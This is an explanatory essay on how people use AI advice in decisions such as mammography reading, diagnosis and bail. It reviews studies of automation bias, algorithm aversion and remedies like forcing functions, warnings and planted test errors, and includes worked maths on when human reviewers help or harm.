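The best way to find out what an explanation does is to show people both right and wrong advice, with and without the explanation. Each participant first judges a case alone, then sees the AI's answer, and software randomly shows or hides the explanation. Every case should appear with the explanation for some people and without it for others, so that the harder cases don't end up mostly in one group.

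The comparison group should see everything that would be on the screen anyway. If a hospital already plans to show a calibrated confidence figure, for example, both groups should see it, so that the test measures what a heat map adds.

The tester then counts, with and without the explanation, how often people adopt right advice over a wrong judgment and how often they keep a right judgment against wrong advice. Overall accuracy in the test can mislead, because the test may deliberately include more wrong advice than people will see at work. The tester should therefore put the changes in the two rates into the formula above, using the number of disagreements of each kind expected in practice. If one kind of error is more harmful, the tester should give it more weight.

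Most tests will be too small to detect a loss of resistance. A tester needs about 280 cases in which the person starts out right and the advice is wrong, half with the explanation and half without, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in resistance from 80% to 65%. Chanda's study had 48 such cases in total.

Tests should also include some explanations that are on topic but don't support the answer, as Chanda and colleagues suggest for citations. If people switch to the AI's answer just as often when they see these, they probably aren't checking the explanations.

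## Reducing acceptance of wrong advice

People can accept wrong advice in two ways. They make an error of *commission* when they act on it, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman for more tests because the AI marked a harmless spot. They make an error of *omission* when they fail to act because the AI raised no alarm, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the AI did not mark.

One early explanation for automation bias, according to Mikhaylova and colleagues, was that people monitoring an automated system become complacent and stop watching closely. Researchers who studied pilots later traced it to a mental shortcut, in which people use the machine's output instead of looking for information themselves. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* adds that heavy workloads, complex tasks, time limits and trust in the system make this bias more likely.

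| What goes wrong | What a log of decisions would show |
|---|---|
| Commission | The initial judgment is right, the AI wrongly recommends action, and the final decision follows it |
| Omission | People miss more of the problems the AI didn't flag than they do when working alone |
| Less checking because errors are rare | After a long run of right advice, people spend less time per case and catch fewer mistakes |
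| Time pressure | People accept more wrong advice when the queue is long, on cases of similar difficulty |
| Belief that the machine knows better | People abandon even confident initial judgments without looking at the case again |

To pick up omissions, the log has to treat the absence of a mark as advice that nothing is wrong.

Checking less when errors are rare can be reasonable. Suppose a proper check takes two minutes and catches half of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong once in 10 cases, people catch one error for every 40 minutes of checking. If it is wrong once in 200 cases, catching one takes more than 13 hours. That may still be worthwhile when the error is a missed cancer, but a busy person might understandably stop checking.

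With a language model, the log can also record what people do with the text. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people worked on tasks such as summarising an article, using a model whose answers contained planted misinformation. According to the summary of this experiment in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the people who over-relied most on the model tended to copy whole paragraphs and to start without reading the task properly. They sometimes hesitated over the misinformation but accepted it anyway.

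### Wrong advice on mammograms

Experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each one. Its first 10 suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

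| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the AI when its rating was too high. But the table compares different mammograms, and the radiologists had the AI's suggestion for all of them, so we don't know how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly without it.

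In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (about ten cancers) alone to 39% (five or six) with the AI.

The AI's false alarms had no such effect. On the 14 healthy cases where the AI had wrongly marked something, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% alone to 39% with the AI. Perhaps marks with low scores reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case where the AI gave its marks suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm when reading it alone, but only two did with the AI.

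The researchers suggest that vendors set their software to miss fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. If this produced more marks, reading would take longer, because readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. By design, the AI was wrong on 28 of the study's 60 cases. In real screening, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer, nearly all the extra marks would fall on healthy women, and readers might dismiss them less carefully.

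### Doctors trained to question a chatbot

Training doesn't fully protect people either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

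The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians got recommendations without errors. The researchers planted errors in the other half's recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The flawed advice contained errors in three of the six cases. If it did no harm on the other three, the gap in correct first-choice diagnoses on the cases with errors was about 29 points.

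NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that consulting the AI was optional and that about 70% of each group did so. So a course in critical evaluation and the freedom to ignore the AI were not enough to prevent the drop.

Every participant had received the training, so the trial doesn't show that the training was useless. The trial also had no group working without AI. On the three flawed cases, one group could see right advice and the other wrong advice, so the gap between their scores combines the harm from wrong advice with the lost benefit of right advice. If doctors without AI would have scored halfway between the two groups, only half of the gap would be harm.

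### When call workers overruled the score

People sometimes resist wrong advice well at work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, the workers saw a risk score of 1 to 20 that a model calculated from public records. Some high-risk cases were labelled "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

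A technical fault sometimes gave the model wrong data, such as a zero where the records had a real entry. The researchers recalculated the scores and looked at what workers had done when the score on the screen was wrong. Among cases shown with scores of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest.

They seem to have chosen well. Among the cases they investigated with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency later provided services in more than half of those whose scores were too low, and in 15% of the rest. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that wrongly carried the mandatory label, compared with 66% of all cases that carried it and about 45% of cases overall.

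These workers had information that the model lacked. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family's real history in the county's records where the model had received a zero. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. A radiologist who has only the same image as the AI has no comparable way to catch its mistakes.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think that the workers' access to the records and their experience of working without the tool probably helped, but the study couldn't test this. The study counts a score as wrong when it differs from what the model would have produced with the right data, so the workers' success with faulty data doesn't show that they could tell when a properly working model had misjudged a family.

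Even so, keeping the original records one click away is a sensible precaution. But people need time to read them, and a manager who sets targets based on the AI's speed may not allow that time.

### Making people think before they accept

Many other remedies have had few good tests. More generally, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems improve quickly, while evidence on their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. One of the main experiments on reducing over-reliance dates from 2021 and used a simulated AI that gave advice about food.

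*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that make someone think at the moment of deciding. It traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues analysed the choices of 199 online participants who looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. The AI's choice of ingredient was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

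| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions by a quarter, but people using them still did much worse than people with no AI on the meals where the AI was wrong. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another.

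Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point, even though people did 19 points better on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong. That improvement alone should have added nearly 5 points overall, so the figures in the table imply that people did about 5 points worse when the AI was right. Forcing seems to have made them reject some good advice along with the bad.

When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they trusted least and least wanted to use. This correlation could arise partly because people who trust an AI more also follow it more, whatever the design. Average trust and preference weren't significantly lower with forcing designs, although people found those designs more complex.

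A delay of 30 seconds on each of 100 scans would also take 50 minutes out of a radiologist's day.

Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs did worst among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The paper also cites a study in which showing part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers, but showing the whole solution reduced it more. Holding back information can make people think but also deprive them of what they need to find the mistake.

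Answering first may also make people cling to their own answer, as the knee radiologists did. Mikhaylova and colleagues suggest asking people to estimate how likely a condition is, then having the software combine that estimate with the AI's known error rates. People could move a slider to see how much their estimate affects the result. This might make it easier for them to change their minds without simply giving in, but Mikhaylova and colleagues only proposed the idea and reported no results.

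### Training and warnings

Some training makes people doubt an AI more selectively. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a workshop on using language models for a science task. Students who attended accepted 51.5% of the vaguely worded prompts suggested to them, while other students accepted 66.7%. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted well-worded prompts. Workshop students also judged the AI's answers more accurately. But the trial in Pakistan suggests that people who have learned to evaluate an AI's answers can still accept bad ones.

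A standing warning takes almost no effort to add, but probably achieves little once people stop noticing it. A 2026 randomised trial in the journal *Medical Education* gives its result in its title, *"ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail*.

A warning about a particular answer looks more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the study, 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and saw each recommendation with a traffic light and a numerical rating. Each rating was an average across three language models from different families.

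Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, although the true gain could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell which helped. We also can't tell from the overall score whether the physicians became better at rejecting wrong advice, at accepting right advice, or both.

Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to spot. When a language model makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may make the same one and give it a green light. Before using such a system, a hospital should measure how often the AI's real mistakes get a green light, because a false green could make doctors even less likely to check the advice.

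### Planting test errors

If people stop checking an AI's advice because errors are rare, one remedy is to add deliberate errors. Airport security software already does something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into scans of bags. In a joint decision, the AI would occasionally give wrong advice on a case with a known answer, then reveal the error before anyone acted on it. Some of the test errors should be omissions, such as leaving a known tumour unmarked.

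Trying to reduce acceptance of wrong advice may make people trust good advice less too. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. People saw it fail one, three or five times. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

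Bidding less for a less reliable tool is reasonable. But if a hospital plants errors in its AI's advice, the AI will seem less reliable than it is, so staff need to know afterwards which errors were planted and how often the AI makes real ones.

Whether the tool had failed on simple or complicated diagrams made no significant difference to the bids. This matters because leading AI systems can excel at hard tasks and fail at easier ones, as Bengio and colleagues point out. People therefore need to learn where an AI goes wrong as well as how often. Test errors should resemble the AI's real mistakes, since random errors may teach people only to be more suspicious in general.

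Planting errors also takes staff time and requires a reliable way to stop the wrong advice from reaching a patient. The experiment on diagrams measured willingness to use a tool rather than vigilance, so it does not show whether planted errors would make doctors catch more real ones.

### Raising the stakes

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested whether people check an AI more carefully when a mistake matters more. In the study, 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease in virtual creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. Some were told that the disease was mild, and stood to lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. Others were told that it was life-threatening, and stood to lose £4.50 if their accuracy fell below 90%.

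With the AI's help, the high-stakes group took longer over each decision than the low-stakes group but was no more accurate overall, and it made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. The median high-stakes participant kept 33% of their correct judgments when the AI's advice was wrong, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group, though that difference could be due to chance. Both groups rated the task about equally important, so the experiment may not have changed how much people cared.

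In the maze experiment described in the previous section, a larger bonus did reduce over-reliance, possibly because anyone can verify a route through a maze with enough effort. When extra effort doesn't settle the question, as with an ambiguous image, an anxious person may prefer to share the blame with the machine.

Making people answer for their decisions might work better than raising the stakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. But accountability can push people towards accepting advice if it applies only when they reject it. The call workers, for example, needed a supervisor's approval to overrule a mandatory label but not to follow it.

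A hospital also puts pressure on doctors to agree with the AI if it asks them for a written reason only when they disagree. It could instead ask for reasons on a random sample of decisions, whether or not the doctor agreed. Doctors need time to do this, and it's unfair to hold them accountable for errors they had no time to find.

### Showing advice only when it is needed

Another option is to hide the AI's answer until people ask for it, as Buçinca's experiment did with a button, because people can't follow wrong advice they never see. This takes little effort, and people who don't need help can ignore the button. But physicians in the Pakistan trials could also choose whether to consult the AI, and in the first trial the flawed advice still lowered their scores. And people are unlikely to ask for help when they are confident but wrong.

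The software could instead decide when to show its answer. Mikhaylova and colleagues describe proposals to base this decision on how much someone has relied on the AI in the past, or on whether the person or the AI does better on similar cases. This requires a second model to predict the person's behaviour, and that model will make mistakes too.

A simpler rule is to record the person's answer first and show the AI's answer only if it differs. This saves time, but people will soon learn that no advice means the AI agrees. If a radiologist and the AI both miss a tumour, the lack of advice will reassure the radiologist just as a wrong "normal" from the AI would.

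## Reducing rejection of right advice

When the knee radiologists were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own judgment in 84% of cases. People also cling to their own answers when the advice comes from another person, so a dislike of machines is probably not the whole explanation.

Researchers often measure this with *weight on advice*, which is how far someone moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. If you guess that a stranger weighs 140 pounds, an adviser says 160 and you settle on 146, your weight on the advice is 30%. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, put the usual weight on another person's advice at 30% to 35%. If the adviser is about as good as you are, a weight of 50% would generally give a more accurate estimate.

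People are more likely to reject right advice when they are confident in their own view. The estimates in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on AI recommendations, suggest that people give an AI less weight the surer they are. That is sensible only if they tend to be right when they feel sure.

Support from a second source can also lead people to keep a wrong answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players formed nine teams, each with two AI teammates per game. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw what both AIs had answered, and then gave a final answer. Seeing the AIs' answers raised the players' overall accuracy from 42.8% to 81.7%. But when one AI had the right answer and the other backed the players' wrong one, the players failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Their mistake was understandable,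 since two of the three answers agreed.

### Losing trust in the better forecaster

People can also turn against an AI because they have seen it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five studies. In the first, 361 people used details from MBA students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Before the main task, one group saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model along with the true results, a second made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

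Everyone then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose the model, even if they had seen it outperform them. The model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for people's own.

Seeing their own mistakes didn't make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts. In two later studies on airline traffic, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, but seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it. The same happened when people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in their own work can't fully explain the pattern.

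In most of the studies, people who hadn't seen the model's forecasts were more confident in the model than in the human forecaster. Aversion to the model seems to have started with disappointment in its forecasts rather than a general dislike of algorithms.

The quiz players were slower to give up on an AI. On some questions, an AI could answer for the team unless the players had muted it. One AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the right answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. But in hindsight, 73% of muting decisions came later than they should have.

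Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, and that making a task seem more objective increases trust. In one of their tests, described in Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, more people clicked on an advert for an algorithm's dating advice when the advert praised the use of "objective, quantifiable data". Such wording is a questionable remedy for a hospital or a forum, because it can raise trust without improving the advice.

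### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg and colleagues found nearly the opposite of aversion to algorithms. They asked 202 people to estimate someone's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds. The true weight was 164 pounds. On average, people moved their estimates 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people.

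The preference also appeared in forecasts of song rankings and of how attractive one person would find another. Predicting attraction is highly subjective, so that finding fits poorly with Castelo's results.

Much of the conflict with Dietvorst's results comes from differences in what the researchers compared. Logg's participants weighed an algorithm's advice against the same advice from other people, without having seen the algorithm fail. Most of Dietvorst's participants chose between a model and themselves, and the aversion appeared after they had seen the model's errors. Logg and colleagues point out that the groups that hadn't seen the model perform chose it more often than the human forecaster.

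Logg's participants also underused the algorithm. Its estimate of 163 pounds was the average of 415 people's guesses, so participants should have given it far more than half the weight. "Algorithm appreciation" therefore means only that they discounted the algorithm's advice less than they discounted other people's.

The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced professional forecasters relied on algorithms less than the public did, which made them less accurate. Doctors using an AI are more like these forecasters than like people guessing a stranger's weight, because they are experts with their own views and will eventually see the AI fail.

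### Radiologists who used the AI and gained nothing

Someone might also discount an AI because they believe it only repeats what they already know. For example, a radiologist could reason that the AI has seen the same X-ray and so adds nothing. The radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) seem to have underestimated how much the AI's information overlapped with their own, but they still gave the AI too little weight.

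In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. They gave their own probability for each abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. For the reference standard, an abnormality counted as present if the average probability from five chest specialists was above 50%.

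The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its probabilities, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but theirs came no closer to the reference standard on average. The AI helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI was not given, did improve the radiologists' readings.

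To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined the two sources. They worked with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that an abnormality is present:

final log-odds = 0.26 × (strength of the AI's evidence) + 0.88 × (radiologist's own log-odds)

An ideal reader would have a weight of 1 in both places. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI supplies independent evidence that should quadruple those odds. An ideal reader would move to 50%, but a radiologist with the estimated weights would move only to about 30%.

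Giving the AI too little weight wastes good advice, but it can't explain why the AI made some readings worse. Agarwal and colleagues show that people who make only this mistake still move in the right direction, but not far enough. They attribute the worse readings to a version of correlation neglect, which, as described earlier, means treating overlapping evidence as independent.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives a particular patient a 30% chance of having it. That figure alone is a reason for concern, but it should make the radiologist slightly less worried if they have already noticed a suspicious shadow and the AI usually gives a much higher figure when a shadow like that turns out to be the condition. When the AI's figure was between 20% and 60%, radiologists tended to raise their estimates where an ideal reader would have lowered them.

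This makes "trust the AI more" risky advice. A radiologist who followed it without allowing for the overlap would give the AI more weight even when that was the wrong direction to move.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its answer, unless someone can correct these mistakes. The choice would depend on the probability the AI gives. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the most accurate version of this policy made fewer costly errors than radiologists alone and saved about $4.90 of radiologist time per case. If a missed diagnosis is expensive enough, 51% of cases go to a radiologist under this policy, mostly without the AI's answer.

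Several things count against applying this policy everywhere. The AI dates from 2019, and 48% of the radiologists improved with its help. The policy also deals with one abnormality at a time, so if the AI handles the lungs but a radiologist still has to look at the heart on the same X-ray, the hospital may save little time. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists saw the AI's scores and did well, which shows that combining the two can work.

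### When a reviewer does more harm than good

Even a careful reviewer can make a good AI worse. Suppose an AI's answer stands unless a reviewer overturns it. The AI is wrong at rate *e*, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors but also overturns a share *f* of its right answers. Review then changes the share of right answers by:

c × e − f × (1 − e)

This is positive only while:

f < c × e / (1 − e)

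The table applies this to a reviewer who corrects 40% of the AI's errors. In the last column, the reviewer also overturns 1% of the AI's right answers.

| AI's error rate | Break-even share of right answers overturned | Change in right answers per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | +72 |
| 10% | 4.4% | +31 |
| 5% | 2.1% | +10.5 |
| 2% | 0.8% | −1.8 |
| 1% | 0.4% | −5.9 |

With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer corrects 20 errors in 1,000 cases and spoils about 10 right answers. With an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, the same reviewer corrects 4 errors and still spoils about 10 right answers. Once the AI's error rate falls below about 2.4%, this reviewer spoils more answers than they correct, even though they are no worse at the job.

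Even with a much weaker AI, the knee radiologists lost more right answers by overturning its advice than they gained. They ended up with the right answer in 66% of the cases where the AI was wrong, which would have made up for overturning up to 16% of its right answers, but they overturned 20%.

The most important assumption is that all errors do equal harm. If the errors a reviewer corrects are *k* times as harmful as the ones the reviewer introduces, the break-even share is *k* times as high. Suppose the AI's errors are missed cancers and the reviewer's are unnecessary follow-up tests. Agarwal's radiologists made choices that implied a miss was about twice as bad as a false alarm. At an AI error rate of 1%, that raises the break-even share from 0.4% to 0.8%, so a reviewer who overturns 1% still does slightly more harm than good. If a miss is ten times as bad, the share rises to 4% and the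 reviewer is well worth having. But if the reviewer also dismisses cancers that the AI found, the errors the reviewer introduces could be more harmful than the ones they correct.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer's habits stay the same. A better AI's errors may be harder to spot, which would lower *c*, and people may overrule it less often as they come to trust it, which would lower *f*. A hospital should therefore measure both rates again after each major update. It can also use planted errors, described in the previous section, to estimate *c*, as Margondai and colleagues suggest. Measuring *f* takes many cases when the AI is good. Even if a reviewer overturned none of 750 right answers, the true rate could be 0.4%.

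### Letting people adjust the advice

One remedy is to let people adjust the advice slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict students' percentile ranks on a maths test. They could choose to use a statistical model, knowing that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The model was chosen by 32% of people when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and by 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

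Letting people adjust the model's forecasts only very slightly worked almost as well. In another of their studies, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, 71% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% when they could move it by up to 2. People's forecasts improved because more of them used the model.

The way changes are limited matters. Some people could change 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by as much as they liked. This option was just as popular, but in the study on airline traffic, their forecasts were no better than those of people who couldn't change the model at all. They made larger changes, and those who rejected the model made especially poor forecasts.

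The benefit is less clear for a typical joint decision. Two studies included a group who saw the model's forecasts and could use them as they wished. In both, this group also did better than people who had to choose between using the forecasts unchanged and not using them at all. Doctors who receive advice can usually use it as they wish already. Small adjustments also suit numbers, such as a predicted length of stay, better than a choice between "torn" and "normal".

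### Feedback and stated reasons

Showing people how their past overrides turned out is an obvious remedy, though the form of the feedback probably matters. Dietvorst's first experiments suggest that a list of the AI's mistakes could backfire, even if people also see their own mistakes. A count of how many of their overrides were right is more relevant. With an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer in the table would overrule it about 14 times in 1,000 cases and be right in about 4 of those. Seeing "4 out of 14" might persuade them to hesitate. But someone has to establish the right answer in each case, and 14 overrides are too few to judge a person by.

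The quiz players offer some indirect support, since they saw how their AI teammates performed. When their two AIs disagreed, they picked the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% later. But the topics and AI teammates changed between rounds, so feedback may not explain all of the improvement. The players also didn't get a tally of their overrides.

Another option is to make people give a reason before they overrule the AI. As the previous section noted, asking for reasons only when people disagree pushes them towards agreement. That may be worth accepting where they reject far too much right advice. But a reviewer whose overrides do more harm than good will still do net harm unless the requirement prevents a larger share of bad overrides than of good ones. If it halves both, the reviewer in the last row of the table corrects 2 errors and spoils about 5 right answers, which halves the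 net harm but doesn't remove it.

Written reasons could help with this if someone checks which kinds turn out to be sound. Gor and colleagues did a similar check using recordings of the quiz teams. Decisions that relied on the players' own knowledge were right 92% of the time, compared with 52% for those that relied on the AIs' confidence scores. A hospital that found such a gap could tell its doctors which reasons to distrust. The same records would show whether people overrule the AI more often for some groups than for others, which the next section covers.

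### Limiting when people can overrule the AI

A stricter policy allows overrides only in named circumstances, such as a blurred image or a relevant fact that the AI didn't have. The second is Meehl's broken-leg exception. Agarwal's results give this exception some support, because radiologists did better when they had a clinical history that the AI lacked.

The main objection is that nobody can list every circumstance in advance. The most important override may be a response to a problem nobody foresaw, such as a scanner fault that makes a whole day's images look healthy, and a rule that blocks careless overrides will also block that override.

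How much this matters depends on how bad the rare case is. In the last row of the table, banning all overrides would prevent a net 59 errors per 10,000 cases. Suppose that in those 10,000 cases the ban also blocks one override that would have averted a disaster. The ban then does more harm than good if the disaster is more than 59 times as bad as an ordinary error. A misread scan that leads to a death could easily be that much worse than one that leads to a repeat test.

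The law may also rule out a ban on overriding the AI. Once the EU's rules for high-risk systems apply, the people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output.

As a compromise, people could overrule the AI for any reason, but overrides outside the listed circumstances would go to a second reader. In the comparison of the confirmation tree with ordinary advice, second readers sided against the AI in 47% of disputes where it was wrong and 29% where it was right. If those rates applied to every override by the reviewer in the last row, the net loss would fall from about 6 right answers per 1,000 cases to about 1. The rates come from other tasks, so a hospital would have to measure its own. In an emergency, the first reader would need to act at once and have the second check afterwards.

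## Checking the final decisions for bias

Suppose a court uses an AI that recommends releasing 70% of defendants before trial in each of two groups. Reviewers overturn 10% of the release recommendations in one group and 20% in the other, and follow the rest of the AI's advice. The final release rates are then 63% (0.70 × 0.90) and 56% (0.70 × 0.80). An audit of the AI's recommendations alone would miss this 7-percentage-point gap.

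Bias against a group can enter a joint decision in several ways. People may pass on the model's bias, or follow its advice more readily when the advice fits a stereotype. They may overrule the model more often for one group than for another, for good or bad reasons. Over months of use, people and the model may learn each other's biases.

### Errors that outlast the AI

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making a model's mistakes after they stop using it. Participants looked at pictures of tissue with dark and light cells and used the more common colour to decide whether a patient had an invented disease. A simulated AI was right about 50 of 60 samples and wrong about the 10 that were 40% dark and 60% light.

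The task was easy, and people without the AI got only about 6% of those 40/60 samples wrong. In an experiment with 199 people, those using the AI got 35% wrong. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had used it still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for those who never had. On samples split exactly 50/50, which the AI had never judged, they chose the answer it had wrongly given on the 40/60 samples 58% of the time, compared with 43% for the others.

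In a further experiment with 197 people, half used the AI first and then worked alone. They got 37% of the 40/60 samples wrong with the AI and 33% without it. The other half started alone and got 7% wrong, then 37% with the AI. Practising alone first didn't protect them, and neither did noticing that the AI made mistakes, which 81% of the participants said they did.

Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have learned a wrong rule from the AI, or may have needed time to start looking carefully again. The first explanation seems more likely, because people made few errors on other samples after the AI was gone, and careless looking wouldn't explain why they leaned towards the AI's answer on the 50/50 samples. But the researchers tested people straight after they had used the AI, so we don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day.

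The effect appeared again in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), which also tested a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people were wrong on the type of sample that the AI always got wrong.

| Group | With the AI | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 198 people: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
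| 198 people: warning | 17% | about 14% |
| 243 people: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 243 people: warning | 32% | 15% |
| 243 people: never used the AI | 4% | 6% |

The warning clearly helped in the first of these experiments. In the larger one, people with and without the warning did not differ significantly at either stage. The researchers still conclude that the warning reduced inherited bias, because once the AI was removed, only people without the warning did significantly worse than those who had never used the AI. That is weaker evidence than a clear difference between the two groups that used the AI would be.

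The bias in these experiments concerns a type of tissue sample, not a group of people. It would become unequal treatment if that type were more common in one group, for example if an AI misread images from older scanners and most of those scanners were in poorer districts.

Vicente and Matute cite some evidence from more realistic decisions. In an experiment by Adam and colleagues, biased advice on mental health emergencies strongly influenced both experts and non-experts, while people without the advice showed no bias. In a case study by Kwong and colleagues, clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues think the clinicians had intuitively worked out which criteria the model used.

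### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Even if a model makes mistakes at the same rate for every group, people may accept those mistakes more often for some groups than for others. Suppose it wrongly predicts poor performance for 10% of good teachers in each group. If officials accept 60% of these wrong predictions for minority teachers and 40% for other teachers, they will wrongly mark down 6% of good minority teachers and 4% of other good teachers.

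Three experiments in the Netherlands tested for this pattern, called *selective adherence*. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first experiment, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no sign of automation bias.

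In the second experiment, with 904 people, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert, so replacing the expert with an algorithm would not have removed this bias.

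The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm, with discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants might already have been less prone to selective adherence before the scandal, or the earlier result might have been due to chance.

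### Judges who depart from the recommendation

The economist Alex Albright studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient bail 30% to 40% more likely. Albright suggests that judges had less to lose from a mistake because the recommendation reduced their responsibility for it. This is the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, since the algorithm may have shielded the judges from blame.

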